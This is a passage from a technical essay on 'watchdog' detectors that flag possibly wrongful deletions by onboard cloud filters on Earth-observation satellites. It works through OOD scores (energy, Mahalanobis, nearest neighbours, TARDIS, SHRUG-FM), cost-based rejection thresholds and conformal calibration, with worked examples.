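These experiments used only synthetic points and digits, but a cloud filter could have the same problem. An autoencoder trained on correctly discarded cloud learns to rebuild large, bright, smooth areas. An ice sheet is also large, bright and smooth, so it could get a low reconstruction error, which would let the satellite delete it. A familiar sky full of small, ragged clouds could get a high error because fine detail is hard to compress. A low error is therefore weak evidence that a deletion is safe, and the range checks are still needed even when the autoencoder raises no flag.

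### Novelty detection on EO-1

Detectors of unusual images have run in orbit, but for a different purpose. The EO-1 tests included one alongside the two cloud detectors. It had no training set and scored each pixel by how much it stood out from its surroundings:

S(p) = (1/M) Σ_i |p − i| P(i)

Here p is the pixel's brightness, P(i) is the number of pixels with brightness i in a window 31 pixels wide, and M scales the result. A bright roof in a dark field scores high, while a pixel in a uniform snowfield scores close to zero. The software calculated the score in three visible bands and kept the highest value.

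Wagstaff and colleagues obtained 19 results, with runs averaging 160 minutes on the satellite's slow processor. The high-scoring areas included mountains, streambeds, buildings and the edges of clouds. An earlier version on IPEX, a CubeSat, had picked out small lakes in Tibet without any training. Both versions were meant to find unusual features that might deserve higher downlink priority.

These scores would have been poorly suited to checking the cloud detectors, and the EO-1 software did not use them that way. They compare a pixel with its neighbours, so they don't show whether a detector has been trained on similar scenes. An unbroken snowfield that a detector mistook for cloud would score low, while ordinary broken cloud would score high along every edge. Wagstaff and colleagues did foresee that a complete onboard system would have to combine several modules' decisions.

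### The marine anomaly detector on Φsat-2

The Φsat-2 marine detector comes closer to a watchdog, because it does compare new images with a learned idea of normal. Szywala and colleagues built it as a chain of small models:

1. The software cuts the image into patches of 32 × 32 pixels.
2. A classifier separates sea from everything else, pixel by pixel, and keeps the patches with enough sea.
3. An encoder compresses each patch into 16 numbers. The team trained it with SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to give similar codes to altered copies of the same patch.
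4. A Gaussian mixture model, which describes the codes of normal sea as several overlapping bell-shaped clusters, gives the patch a score between 0 and 1. The score rises as the code moves away from the clusters.
5. If the score passes a threshold, another classifier can label the pixels as sea, oil, algae or sediment.

This system scores the code itself rather than rebuilding the image as an autoencoder does, so it avoids errors caused by fine detail. One weakness is that unfamiliar images can have codes close to those of normal ones, as Bouman and Heskes found with their autoencoders.

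The version trained on simulated images treated large areas of normal sea as anomalous in real ones. The team then retrained every stage on 16 real images and tested on eight others. Below, precision is the share of flagged patches that were truly anomalous, and recall is the share of anomalous patches that the detector flagged.

| Training and test data | Anomaly | Test images | Precision | Recall |
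|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Algae | 2 | 82.6% | 63.9% |
| Simulated | Sediment | 5 | 66.5% | 55.1% |
| Simulated | Oil | 10 | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| Real, after retraining | Algae or sediment | 8 | 100% | 89.2% |

The figures can't show how much of the improvement came from using real images. The team looked at the old version's output on only two real images and didn't score it. They also changed the test by leaving out oil and any pixels the annotators couldn't confidently assign, such as the blurred margin between clear water and a plume. Only two of the eight test images contained anomalies, and the team tested each stage as if the one before it had made no mistakes. Szywala and colleagues advise caution and had not yet uploaded the retrained version to the satellite.

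Oil may remain undetectable even with more examples, because it stands out better in shortwave infrared, which the Φsat-2 camera doesn't record. A watchdog that relies on the image has the same limit, because no score can recover a difference the sensor didn't capture.

The detector is meant to find interesting scenes. IRT Saint Exupéry's *Anomaly Detection on Satellites for Marine Environmental Protection*, the developer's pre-launch description, gives two uses: sending the highest-scoring images first and raising alerts about events such as oil spills. For this detector, "normal" means sea without such an event, regardless of what another model may have learned. An image of plain sea would therefore get a low score even if a cloud filter had just discarded it by mistake.

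To use this design as a watchdog, engineers would have to fit the clusters to the primary model's confirmed discards. They would also have to combine the detector's patch scores into one score for each discard decision. A CloudScout tile contains 256 patches of this size. If 1% of the patches in familiar images exceeded the limit, independently of one another, about 92% of familiar tiles would have at least one such patch. Taking the highest patch score would therefore flag nearly every tile unless the limit were much stricter. Averaging the scores would avoid that, but it could hide a small fire that occupied only two or three patches.

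## Scoring the model's internal activations and outputs

Two networks can make different mistakes on the same image, but a score based only on the image is the same for both networks' discard calls. A watchdog can account for some of these differences by reading numbers the primary model has already computed. Each layer of the primary model passes a block of numbers, called activations, to the next layer, and the last layer produces one number per class. The watchdog copies some of these numbers without sending anything back or changing the model's weights, so the discard call is the same as it would be without a watchdog.

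Scoring the activations also saves computing, because they are a summary of the image that the detection model already produces for every discard decision, whereas an autoencoder has to build its own. But the supplier has to expose them. A program compiled for a flight chip may return only the final probability, and engineers then have to recompile it with an extra output. Converting a network for a chip can change its behaviour, so the team should confirm that the new version makes the same discard decisions on a stored set of images.

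### Confidence and energy

The numbers from the last layer are called logits. For a network with K classes and logits f_1 to f_K, softmax gives class k the probability

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

The largest of these probabilities is the softmax confidence, and subtracting it from one gives a simple watchdog score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) tested confidence for detecting wrong answers and OOD inputs. It also warns that the probability is misleading on its own, because networks can assign high confidence to wrong answers, as CloudScout did with the Aral Sea.

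Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a different number from the same logits, the energy:

E(x) = −log Σ_k exp(f_k)

A higher energy should mean a less familiar image. Three invented pairs of logits show how energy differs from confidence:

| Logits for "cloudy" and "not cloudy" | Confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 99.97% | −10.0 |
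| 4, −4 | 99.97% | −4.0 |
| 2, −6 | 99.97% | −2.0 |

With two classes, softmax confidence depends only on the gap between the logits, which is 8 in every row. Energy, E, is close to −f_max, where f_max is the largest logit, so it also depends on how strongly the network responded. The two scores are related by log(confidence) = E + f_max.

Liu and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It gave one of the photographs a softmax confidence of 1.0 and a picture of a house number 0.99, but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11. They then tested both scores on six sets of unfamiliar images, with each score's threshold set to accept 95% of the familiar ones. On average, the softmax score wrongly accepted 51% of the unfamiliar images, and the energy score wrongly accepted 33%.

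The averages were much closer on AUROC, at 90.9% for softmax and 91.9% for energy. AUROC here is the chance that a random unfamiliar image scores above a random familiar one. Softmax did better on two of the six sets. So energy's advantage depends a good deal on where the threshold is set. Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the network on a large collection of unrelated images, which cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted to 3%. But fine-tuning changes the primary model, so a satellite team would have to test its discard decisions again.

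Energy may add little to confidence as a score for a cloud filter with only two classes. The usual training loss depends on the logits only through the probabilities, so adding 5 to both logits changes the energy by 5 but doesn't change the loss. Each training example also pushes the two logits by equal and opposite amounts, which tends to produce mirrored pairs such as (4, −4). If the logits always mirror each other, confidence determines energy, so the two scores rank every discard in the same order. Engineers can easily check this by plotting one score against the other for a few hundred stored discards.

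### Distance from the confirmed discards

The logits reduce everything the network has computed to two numbers, while an earlier layer may have a hundred or more features. In a convolutional layer, each feature is a grid with a value for every position in the image. Taking the average or maximum of each grid gives a list of activations, z. The watchdog can then compare z with the same activations from discards that people have confirmed as correct.

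Ordinary distance is a poor comparison, because some activations vary far more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here μ is the average activation list for the confirmed discards, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. When the activations are uncorrelated, D² is the squared difference from each average divided by that activation's variance, added up. Take two activations with averages of 0 and variances of 4 and 1:

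| Activations | Calculation | D² | Ordinary distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4/4 + 4/1 | 5 | 2.8 |
| (2, 3) | 4/4 + 9/1 | 10 | 3.6 |
| (4, 1) | 16/4 + 1/1 | 5 | 4.1 |

If the activations follow a bell-shaped distribution, 95% of familiar images have a D² below 5.99. Using 5.99 as the limit puts (2, 2) inside and (2, 3) outside. The point (4, 1) is the furthest by straight-line distance but still falls inside, because the first activation often varies that much. Real activations may not be bell-shaped, so a mission would have to set its threshold from data.

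The covariance matrix also helps detect unusual combinations of activations. Suppose two activations each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. Then (1, 1) has a D² of about 1, while (1, −1) has a D² of 20. Each value is ordinary by itself, so separate range checks would pass both points.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) applied the formula to neural networks. Its algorithm measures the distance to the nearest class average in several layers and combines the results. A discard watchdog needs only the average for the discard class, because every image it checks has that label. The algorithm also slightly alters a copy of the image and scores the copy. This step requires a backward pass and another forward pass through the network, so an onboard version would probably leave it out.

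*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that an average and a covariance matrix stand in for the full set of training activations. This saves storage. For 128 activations, the average and matrix contain 8,384 distinct numbers, or about 34 kilobytes at four bytes each. Their size grows roughly with the square of the number of activations. ResNet50's last layer before the logits has 2,048 activations, which would require about 8.4 megabytes, four times the size of the whole CloudScout network.

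Having few confirmed discards can also cause D² to miss unfamiliar images. *Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance matrix often has no inverse, and that the standard remedy is to use the pseudo-inverse instead. Suppose one activation was zero in every confirmed discard and a new image raises it to 50. The ordinary formula would divide by a variance of zero. The pseudo-inverse avoids this by giving the activation no weight, so it adds nothing to D², even though it may be the clearest sign that the image is unfamiliar. With 100 examples and 128 activations, some combinations of activations are certain to have zero variance. Adding a small amount to every variance before inverting the matrix fixes the problem.

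### Nearest neighbours

Using a single average can also give misleading scores when the familiar images form separate groups. Suppose half of the confirmed discards show cloud over sea and have an activation near −3, and the other half show cloud over forest and have an activation near 3. The average is 0, so a new image with an activation of 0 gets the lowest possible Mahalanobis score although it resembles neither group.

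Nearest-neighbour scoring makes no assumption about the shape of the data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) describes a version that works as follows:

1. Run the reference images through the network, copy the activations from the layer before the logits, and scale each list to a length of one. For example, (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8).
2. Do the same for the new image.
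3. Measure its distance to every stored list and sort the distances.
4. Use the distance to the k-th nearest list as the score.

The choice of k matters when people wrongly confirm discards. If k is 1, one snowfield wrongly confirmed as cloud would give every similar snowfield a low score, whereas if k is 10, it would take ten such mistakes. But a large k may give a high score to a rare but legitimate kind of scene that has only a few examples in the library. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) applies the same calculation to the reference images to find what distances are normal.

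Scaling every list to the same length removes information about how strongly the network responded. Images that produce (3, 4) and (30, 40) end up at the same point, although the network responded ten times as strongly to the second. The energy score is sensitive to the strength of the response, so the two scores may be useful together.

Segmentation networks label every pixel, which allows a finer comparison. *Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) scores each position by the average distance from its activations to the k closest in a library of reference activations. A watchdog would have to reduce the resulting map of unfamiliar areas to one score for each discard decision, as with the marine detector's patches.

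The library takes up more space than a covariance matrix. Storing 128 activations for each of 5,000 confirmed discards takes about 2.6 megabytes, slightly more than CloudScout, and the watchdog has to search all of them for each new image. Neither kind of distance helps if the network produces the same activations for ice and cloud, because the watchdog then makes the same error as the primary model.

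### Learning from unlabelled flight images

So far, the watchdog has known only what familiar images look like. Ekim, Tadesse and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*, also use images from the field, without asking anyone to label them. Their method, TARDIS, has five steps:

1. Collect some images from the training data and some from the field. The field images may be familiar, unfamiliar or a mixture.
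2. Run all of them through the frozen model and copy the activations from one layer, keeping the maximum of each grid.
3. Sort the activation lists into clusters of similar ones.
4. Calculate the share of training images in each cluster. If it reaches a set minimum, label everything in the cluster familiar, and otherwise label everything unfamiliar. These are surrogate labels, because nobody has checked them.
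5. Train a small classifier to predict the surrogate labels from the activations. Ekim and colleagues chose logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability.

If, for example, at least 10% of a cluster's images must come from the training set for it to count as familiar, a cluster of 20 images with only one training image is labeled unfamiliar, and so is that training image. Only the small classifier has to run on new images, and its output can serve as the watchdog's score.

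Sending down activations instead of discarded images would suit a satellite with a small downlink budget. A list of 128 activations takes up about half a kilobyte, so the lists for 10,000 discarded images would take up about 5 megabytes, while one full Φsat-2 image takes up about 200 megabytes. A ground team could use the lists to fit the classifier to what the satellite was discarding, even though the images were gone, but it could not tell from the lists which discards were wrong.

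Ekim and colleagues tested the method in 17 setups, none of them involving a discard filter. Ten used EuroSAT, a collection of Sentinel-2 images of European land in ten classes, and each withheld a different class from training. The other seven changed the place, the date or the type of disaster, with one using EuroSAT and six using xBD, a collection of detailed images from before and after disasters. For comparison, the researchers also trained a classifier on the true familiar and unfamiliar labels. A selection of the results shows the range:

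| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | AUROC with true labels | AUROC with surrogate labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nepal floods | US Midwest floods | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Nine land classes | Sea and lakes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Western Europe | Eastern Europe | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Nine land classes | Rivers | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Nine land classes | Highways | 0.63 | 0.56 |

In 13 of the 17 setups, the two versions did not differ significantly in AUROC. The method barely detected highways, scoring close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Even with true labels, its AUROC on them rose only to 0.63, which suggests that the chosen activations held little information about what made those images new, possibly because a road fills a thin strip of an image that otherwise looks like ordinary fields.

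Surrogate labeling was also easier in these tests than it would be in orbit, because every field image was unfamiliar. A real batch of discards would probably contain far more ordinary cloud than anything new, and the clustering would have to separate the two.

The same paper compares TARDIS with the simpler scores by average AUROC:

| Score | New classes | New places, dates or disasters |
|---|---|---|
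| Mahalanobis | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Energy | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Softmax confidence | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| TARDIS | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The bottom row is hard to reconcile with the individual results, which average about 0.88 and 0.95. With those averages, TARDIS would still lead on new places, dates and disasters, but it would fall slightly behind softmax and energy on new classes. The other rows give a reason to try a simple score first, since plain softmax confidence did as well as energy on these satellite images and better than the Mahalanobis distance.

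These figures measure how well a score separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones, but mission operators care about wrong deletions. Ekim and colleagues came closer to measuring these when they applied TARDIS to a model that outlines farm fields, using 500 training patches and 1,200 random patches from around the world. TARDIS mostly marked deserts and polar regions as unfamiliar, which makes sense for a model trained on farmland. Countries where the model performed badly tended to have less skewed TARDIS scores, but the fitted line explained only 16% of the variation between countries.

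### Combining activations with other evidence

An image can have familiar activations and still be hard to judge, so there is a case for combining several kinds of score. Gonzalez-Calabuig, Cohrs and colleagues (2025), in *SHRUG-FM*, did this for a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data that turns an image into a list of activations called an embedding. Smaller networks called decoders then use the embedding to map burn scars, floods or landslides. SHRUG-FM decides whether to accept each map or send it to a person, using three groups of signals:

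- Input signals compare the location's elevation, land cover and similar features with those of the foundation model's training images. They also measure how many training images came from nearby.
- Embedding signals compare the new embedding with 64 typical ones, which stand in for the full training set.
- Uncertainty signals come from several decoders trained for the same task and measure how much their answers differ.

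One of the embedding signals is the distance from a new embedding to the nearest typical one. Another, the nearest centroid distance deficit, adds up how much farther away each of the other typical embeddings is. If the typical embeddings are at 0, 4 and 5 on a line, a new one at −1 scores (5 − 1) + (6 − 1) = 9, because it is much closer to the one at 0 than to the others. A new one at 2 lies between groups and scores only 1. But a new one at −101 also scores 9, because moving it 100 farther away adds 100 to every distance. The first signal is therefore needed as well, since it rises from 1 to 101.

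The main uncertainty signal is mutual information, which distinguishes disagreement between decoders from uncertainty they share. If two decoders both give a pixel a 50% chance of being burnt, they are unsure but agree, so the mutual information is zero. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50%, but the mutual information is 0.64 out of a possible 0.69. This signal requires several trained decoders, so a watchdog can't compute it from one frozen model alone.

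A small decision tree combines the signals using at most three successive tests, such as whether the mutual information exceeds a limit. An operator can see which test led to a rejection, which would help a ground team investigate a flag.

The burn-scar data consisted of 804 images from the United States, with 263 reserved for testing. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues counted a map as a failure if its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was below 0.6, and 33% of the test maps failed. When SHRUG-FM accepted only the half it rated most reliable, 9.0% of the accepted maps failed (about 12 maps), compared with 13.7% (about 18) for mutual information, the best single signal. When it accepted three-quarters of the maps, 22.3% failed, slightly more than the 20.3% for the centroid deficit alone.

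The researchers also removed groups of signals and measured the failure rate averaged over all possible shares of accepted maps:

| Signals available to the tree | Average failure rate |
|---|---|
| Embedding and uncertainty | 0.130 |
| Uncertainty only | 0.138 |
| All three groups | 0.160 |
| Embedding only | 0.198 |
| Input only | 0.351 |

Adding the input signals made the result worse. The figure for all three groups varied by about 0.04 between training runs, so the order of the top three rows is uncertain, but there is no sign in the table that the geographic data helped. Gonzalez-Calabuig and colleagues suggest that these features add noise when there are few training examples, but keep them to help people interpret a rejection. When the full system and mutual information each accepted half of the maps, the full system did no better on floods (10.7% and 10.8% failures) and slightly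 worse on landslides.

In an earlier workshop version, Cohrs, Osika and colleagues found that rejecting low-lying places first gave a lower average failure rate than any single uncertainty signal, at 0.32 against about 0.34. The failures clustered in the low-lying southeastern United States, where the foundation model had few training images. Elevation may have predicted failure only because it identified that region. If a satellite watchdog learned the same rule, there would be no reason to expect it to work on another continent.

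The workshop version also had a weakness that matters more for discards. It averaged uncertainty over the area that the decoders marked as burnt, so it missed a set of bad maps in which they had marked nothing. Discard decisions are often similar, because the model deletes an image after finding nothing of interest in it. Cohrs and colleagues proposed including pixels with a lower probability of being burnt, and the later version tried probability thresholds as low as 5%. A watchdog for discards could avoid the problem by measuring uncertainty over the whole image, though averaging might then hide a small area of disagreement.

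### Predicting performance directly

SHRUG-FM's tree learns from maps whose F1 scores show whether they failed, so it predicts failure and uses unfamiliarity as one of several inputs. The BetterNet watchdog applies a similar approach to the activations of a neural network on a spacecraft. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the Aerospace Corporation, an American research organisation, and its partners. On the ground, engineers fit a statistical model that relates the network's intermediate activations to a chosen performance measure. During the mission, the model predicts that measure from new activations and computes an outlier score that rises when they differ from those used to fit it.

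The network in the test was a pointing controller on a CubeSat. It had to keep a sensor within 30° of a target direction and at least 45° away from the Sun. The team fitted BetterNet on simulations to estimate the chance of meeting both requirements, then applied it to flight data. The predicted performance began to fall at about 900 seconds, nearly six minutes before the satellite stopped meeting the 30° requirement at about 1,250 seconds.

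As the Sun approached the target direction, the controller correctly turned the sensor away to protect it, which made the pointing requirement impossible to meet. A calculation from the Sun's position might have given a similar warning. Hobbs and colleagues show only this scenario, which cannot establish how often BetterNet would miss failures or raise false alarms. The outlier score stayed low throughout because the flight resembled the simulations. That is encouraging for the simulations, but it means the flight did not test whether BetterNet can detect an OOD input.

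The design is still a useful template for a discard watchdog. The trusted region depends on r(x), the chance that a discard like x is wrongful. Engineers could fit a small model to estimate that chance from the activations, but they would need examples of both wrongful and correct discards. CloudScout's ground test would have supplied about 430 wrongful discards among roughly 14,400, enough to try a simple classifier, although those images came from converted Sentinel-2 data. The outlier score would then guard against relying on the estimate where there were no examples, so a snowfield with a low predicted risk but a high outlier score should still raise a flag.

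A pointing controller makes a continuous series of related decisions, so its predicted performance can decline over several minutes before it misses a requirement. A discard watchdog would not get this early warning, because a cloud filter may process open sea in one tile and an ice sheet in the next. The watchdog has to detect a problem with each tile from that tile alone, before the satellite deletes it.

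## Turning a score into a flag

To turn a score into a flag, the mission team has to choose a threshold. It can base the threshold on how serious each kind of mistake is, which requires examples of wrongful discards, or on how many false alarms the mission can tolerate, which requires only examples of correct discards.

### When holding is cheaper than deleting

The standard principle, which Elkan set out in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001), is to choose the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the primary model discards image x, and r(x) is the chance that the discard is wrongful. Let V be the value lost if the satellite deletes an image the mission wanted, and H the cost of holding an image, in storage and radio time. Then

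expected cost of deleting = r(x) × V

expected cost of holding = H

Holding an image has the lower expected penalty when r(x) × V > H, or r(x) > H/V. The ratio H/V is therefore used as α, the limit that defines the trusted region. If losing an image is 20 times as bad as holding one, α is 1/20, or 5%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the same result under its usual name, Chow's rule, which withholds an answer whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds c, where a mistake has a penalty of 1 and withholding an answer has a penalty of c.

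The 5% limit assumes that every held image reaches the ground. If half of the good images are deleted first to free up storage, the expected loss from holding is H plus half of r(x) × V, and the limit doubles to 10%. The limit also depends on the value of the image. An image of a flooded town might be worth 200 holds, which lowers the limit to 0.5%, while one of open ocean might be worth only four, which raises it to 25%. The satellite can calculate where it is pointing, so it could apply different limits to different places.

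With a 5% limit on wrongful discards, an unfamiliar camera justifies holding everything only if more than 5% of the discards are wrongful. This was true of some of the networks that Du and colleagues moved to a new sensor, but not of others.

### From a score to a probability

The rule requires a probability, r(x), but reconstruction errors and distances aren't probabilities. Softmax confidence is at least on a probability scale. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that one minus the largest class probability is the right quantity to threshold, provided the network's probabilities are correct. With CloudScout's probabilities, however, the rule would still have deleted the Aral Sea image.

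Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derive a rule that adds unfamiliarity to the risk of an ordinary mistake. It rejects an input when

a × (1 − largest class probability) + b × P_out(x)/P_in(x) > c

The ratio P_out(x)/P_in(x) compares how common an input like x is in unfamiliar data with how common it is in familiar data, and a, b and c come from the costs. Setting b to zero gives Chow's rule, and setting a to zero gives pure OOD detection. A threshold on confidence alone can provably give arbitrarily bad decisions when some inputs belong to classes the network never learned.

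The rule charges the same cost for every unfamiliar input it accepts, even if the classifier's answer is right. A discard watchdog can allow for correct discards of unfamiliar images with

r(x) = u(x) × r_out + (1 − u(x)) × r_in

where u(x) is the chance that the image is unfamiliar, and r_out and r_in are the shares of wrongful discards among unfamiliar and familiar images. If these shares are 30% and 1%, r(x) passes 5% once u(x) reaches about 14%. The watchdog should therefore flag many images that are probably familiar.

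A more direct approach is to learn r(x) from labelled discards. The team scores a set of discards, has people mark each as correct or wrongful, and fits a logistic curve:

r(s) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × s)))

Suppose the fit gives a = −6 and b = 1. A score of 2 then means a 1.8% chance of a wrongful discard, a score of 3 means 4.7%, and a score of 4 means 11.9%. The chance reaches the 5% limit at a score of 3.06, so that is the threshold.

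*GAMMA_FLOW* (2025), a program that identifies isotopes from their spectra, includes a fit of this kind. It leaves one isotope out of training, labels that isotope's spectra 1 and the known spectra 0, and fits the curve to the most informative feature. The fitted curve separates known from unknown isotopes, so a mission that copied the method exactly would get u(x) rather than r(x). Noise in the spectra also moves the boundary, which suggests a satellite team should refit the curve if the sensor gets noisier.

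The curve's probabilities also depend on the share of wrongful discards in the labelled set. Wrongful discards are rare, so a team might collect equal numbers of wrongful and correct ones to have enough wrongful examples to fit the curve. If only 2.5% of discards in orbit are wrongful, an image that this curve puts at 50% has a 2.5% chance of being a wrongful discard. The team can correct for this by multiplying the odds from the curve by the odds of a wrongful discard in orbit, 0.025/0.975, and dividing by the odds in the labelled set, which are 1 here.

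A few dozen images without an error are weak evidence of a low error rate. Sanoja (2026), in *Selective Monocular Precession Estimation under Geometric and Evaluation Ambiguity*, tested a program that estimates how an object in space is tumbling and withholds its answer when internal checks fail. On 96 synthetic scenes, it gave 38 correct answers and no wrong ones, withheld 57 and failed to finish one. Sanoja warns that zero observed errors does not establish a calibrated risk. At 95% confidence, 38 correct answers out of 38 are compatible with an error rate as high as 7.6%. To show at the same confidence that the error rate in a group of discards is below 5%, people would have to check 59 of them at random and find no mistakes.

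### What the Ariel study gained by rejecting inputs

A team with too few labelled mistakes to fit a curve can still try a range of thresholds and measure the gain from each. *Operational range bounding of spectroscopy models with anomaly detection* (Simões, Casale and colleagues, 2024) did this for Ariel, a planned ESA mission to study the atmospheres of about 1,000 planets around other stars. The primary model predicts a planet's spectrum from the dimming of its star as the planet passes in front. This model does not discard any inputs, and all the data were simulated.

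The watchdog was an isolation forest, a set of trees that split the data at random values of random features. An unusual point tends to end up alone after a few splits, so the average number of splits is the score. *Machine Learning in Astronomy* (2019) cites a comparison in which isolation forests found the most obvious outliers but missed subtle ones.

Simões and colleagues fitted one forest to the inputs, a second to the true spectra, used to detect implausible predictions, and a third to SHAP values, which measure how much each input contributed to a prediction. All three scores had only a moderate rank correlation with the primary model's error, and the SHAP score had the strongest.

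The team then trained on simulations with a realistic instrument and tested on older ones that assumed a perfect instrument. The root-mean-square error rose from 0.0061 to 0.0084. A threshold that rejected about 2% of the inputs cut this error by about 20%. That is a 36% drop in mean squared error, so the rejected 2% must have contributed more than a third of the total squared error.

A cloud filter is unlikely to benefit as much, because the root mean square gives extra weight to a few huge errors, while a wrongful discard counts as one lost image however badly the model misjudged it. The comparison between forests may apply better to cloud filters. All three forests performed about equally well when the threshold rejected no more than 20% of inputs, so a mission with limited computing could reasonably start with the input-only version.

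Some of the same researchers have since tried to estimate the error itself. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (Grens, Simões and colleagues, 2026) calculates how strongly each training example influences a new prediction, then combines these influences with the model's known errors on the training examples. The resulting error estimate is deliberately cautious and doesn't require the correct answer for the new input. A satellite team could compare this estimate with a cost limit more easily than they could compare an isolation-forest score, but a version for discards would need examples of wrongful discards in the training data.

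### Conformal calibration

Early in a mission there may be almost no confirmed wrongful discards. Conformal calibration needs only correct ones. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, describe the method, which works like this for a discard watchdog:

1. Set aside n confirmed discards that played no part in building the score. These are the calibration set.
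2. Compute the score of each one.
3. For a new discard, count how many calibration scores are at least as high as its own.
4. Calculate p = (1 + that count) / (n + 1), and flag the discard if p is at most 0.05.

If seven of 199 calibration discards score at least as high as the new discard, p is 8/200, or 0.04, and the watchdog raises a flag. If ten do, p is 11/200, or 0.055, and the watchdog doesn't raise a flag.

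If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 scores. The chance that it lands in the top 5% is therefore at most 5%, whatever the score measures. This assumes the images are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution.

An image's p-value can't be lower than 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of calibration discards. With 18 discards, the minimum is 1/19, or 5.3%, which is above the 5% threshold, so the watchdog can never raise a flag. With 19, the minimum is exactly 5%, and the watchdog flags only an image that outscores all of them. The satellite needs to store only a cutoff score, not the whole calibration set. With 1,999 discards, the cutoff is the 100th highest score, and the watchdog flags any image that scores above it.

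The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have collected, but a mission has only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) warns that an "unlucky" set can make the results systematically wrong. With 19 calibration discards, the real false-alarm rate has a 13.5% chance of exceeding 10%. With 1,999, it will almost certainly lie between 4% and 6%.

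*Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) describes a stricter threshold that keeps the rate below the target with a chosen probability. For 90% certainty that the rate stays below 5%, the calibration set must contain at least 45 discards, instead of 19, before any flag is possible.

None of this ensures that the watchdog will catch anything. A score made of random numbers would pass the test, flagging 5% of good discards and only 5% of wrongful ones. Hennhöfer and colleagues likewise say that the quality of the detector affects how many anomalies it finds but not whether the guarantee holds. The 0.05 here is the share of familiar discards that raise a flag. It is unrelated to the 5% limit in the cost rule, which applies to the chance that a particular discard is wrongful.

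Some missions may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the share of flags that are false alarms. The usual method, Benjamini–Hochberg, sorts the p-values of a batch of m images and finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most k × α/m, where α here is the target share. It then flags the k images with the smallest p-values. Hennhöfer and colleagues demonstrated the method on a standard anomaly-detection dataset with a target of 20%. It found 99% of the anomalies, and 18% of its flags were false.

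This is poorly suited to discard decisions. The satellite would have to keep the whole batch until it had every score. Also, if losing an image is as bad as holding 20, a group of flags can be worth acting on even when more than nine in ten are false alarms.

### Which images belong in the calibration set

The calibration set should contain only images the filter discards, because the watchdog scores nothing else. Suppose a filter discards a third of all images, as CloudScout did, and a team sets the threshold so that 5% of all images score above it. The share of discards flagged could then range from zero, if the filter kept all the images above the threshold, to 15%, three times the intended rate, if it discarded them all.

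Tests on land-use images support separate thresholds, though their output was a set of possible classes instead of a flag. They used conformal prediction, which applies the same ranking idea to build sets that contain the right class with a chosen probability. Marchante (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Predictive Uncertainty for Earth Observation Applications*, a presentation from the German Aerospace Center (DLR), found that giving each class its own threshold produced the most precise sets. That method groups the calibration images by their true class, but a watchdog would have to group them by the model's decision because it doesn't know the true class in orbit.

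Neighbouring tiles also cause problems in calibration. Two hundred tiles from four passes may show only four weather systems, so they contain far less information than 200 tiles from different days. The symmetry argument also fails, because a new tile from a fifth pass resembles the calibration tiles less than they resemble one another. A team can reduce the problem by drawing calibration tiles from many separate passes and never splitting a pass between calibration and the data used to build the score.

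### When familiar images change

The 5% guarantee lasts only as long as new familiar discards resemble the calibration set. Here is an invented example in which a satellite starts to spend more time over mountains:

| Discarded scene | Number in calibration set | Number above the threshold | Share of new discards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud over sea | 900 | 18 (2%) | 50% |
| Cloud over mountains | 100 | 32 (32%) | 50% |

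The threshold flagged 50 of the 1,000 calibration discards, or 5%. When half of the later discards are over mountains, it flags 17%, although neither kind of scene is new. A smaller share of mountain scenes than in calibration would reduce false alarms, but the watchdog would probably also catch fewer wrongful discards.

Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024), in *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, studied how to detect such a change onboard. They trained four networks on EuroSAT, used 3,120 images for calibration and added sensor noise to test images. At a 5% error limit, ResNet50's average prediction set grew from 1.2 classes on clean images to 7.7 out of ten under the heaviest random noise, a clear warning. InceptionV3's average stayed near one class because the network remained confident however noisy the images were. Confident errors like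 the one on the Aral Sea would escape this check. The check also relies on an average over many images, so it is better suited to detecting a failing sensor than a single bad discard.

Weighted conformal prediction tries to restore the guarantee instead. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) introduced the idea of weighting each calibration example by how much more common its kind has become:

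w(x) = share of such images now / share in the calibration set

In the example, each sea discard gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and each mountain discard a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The p-value becomes

p = (w_new + total weight of calibration scores at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all calibration scores)

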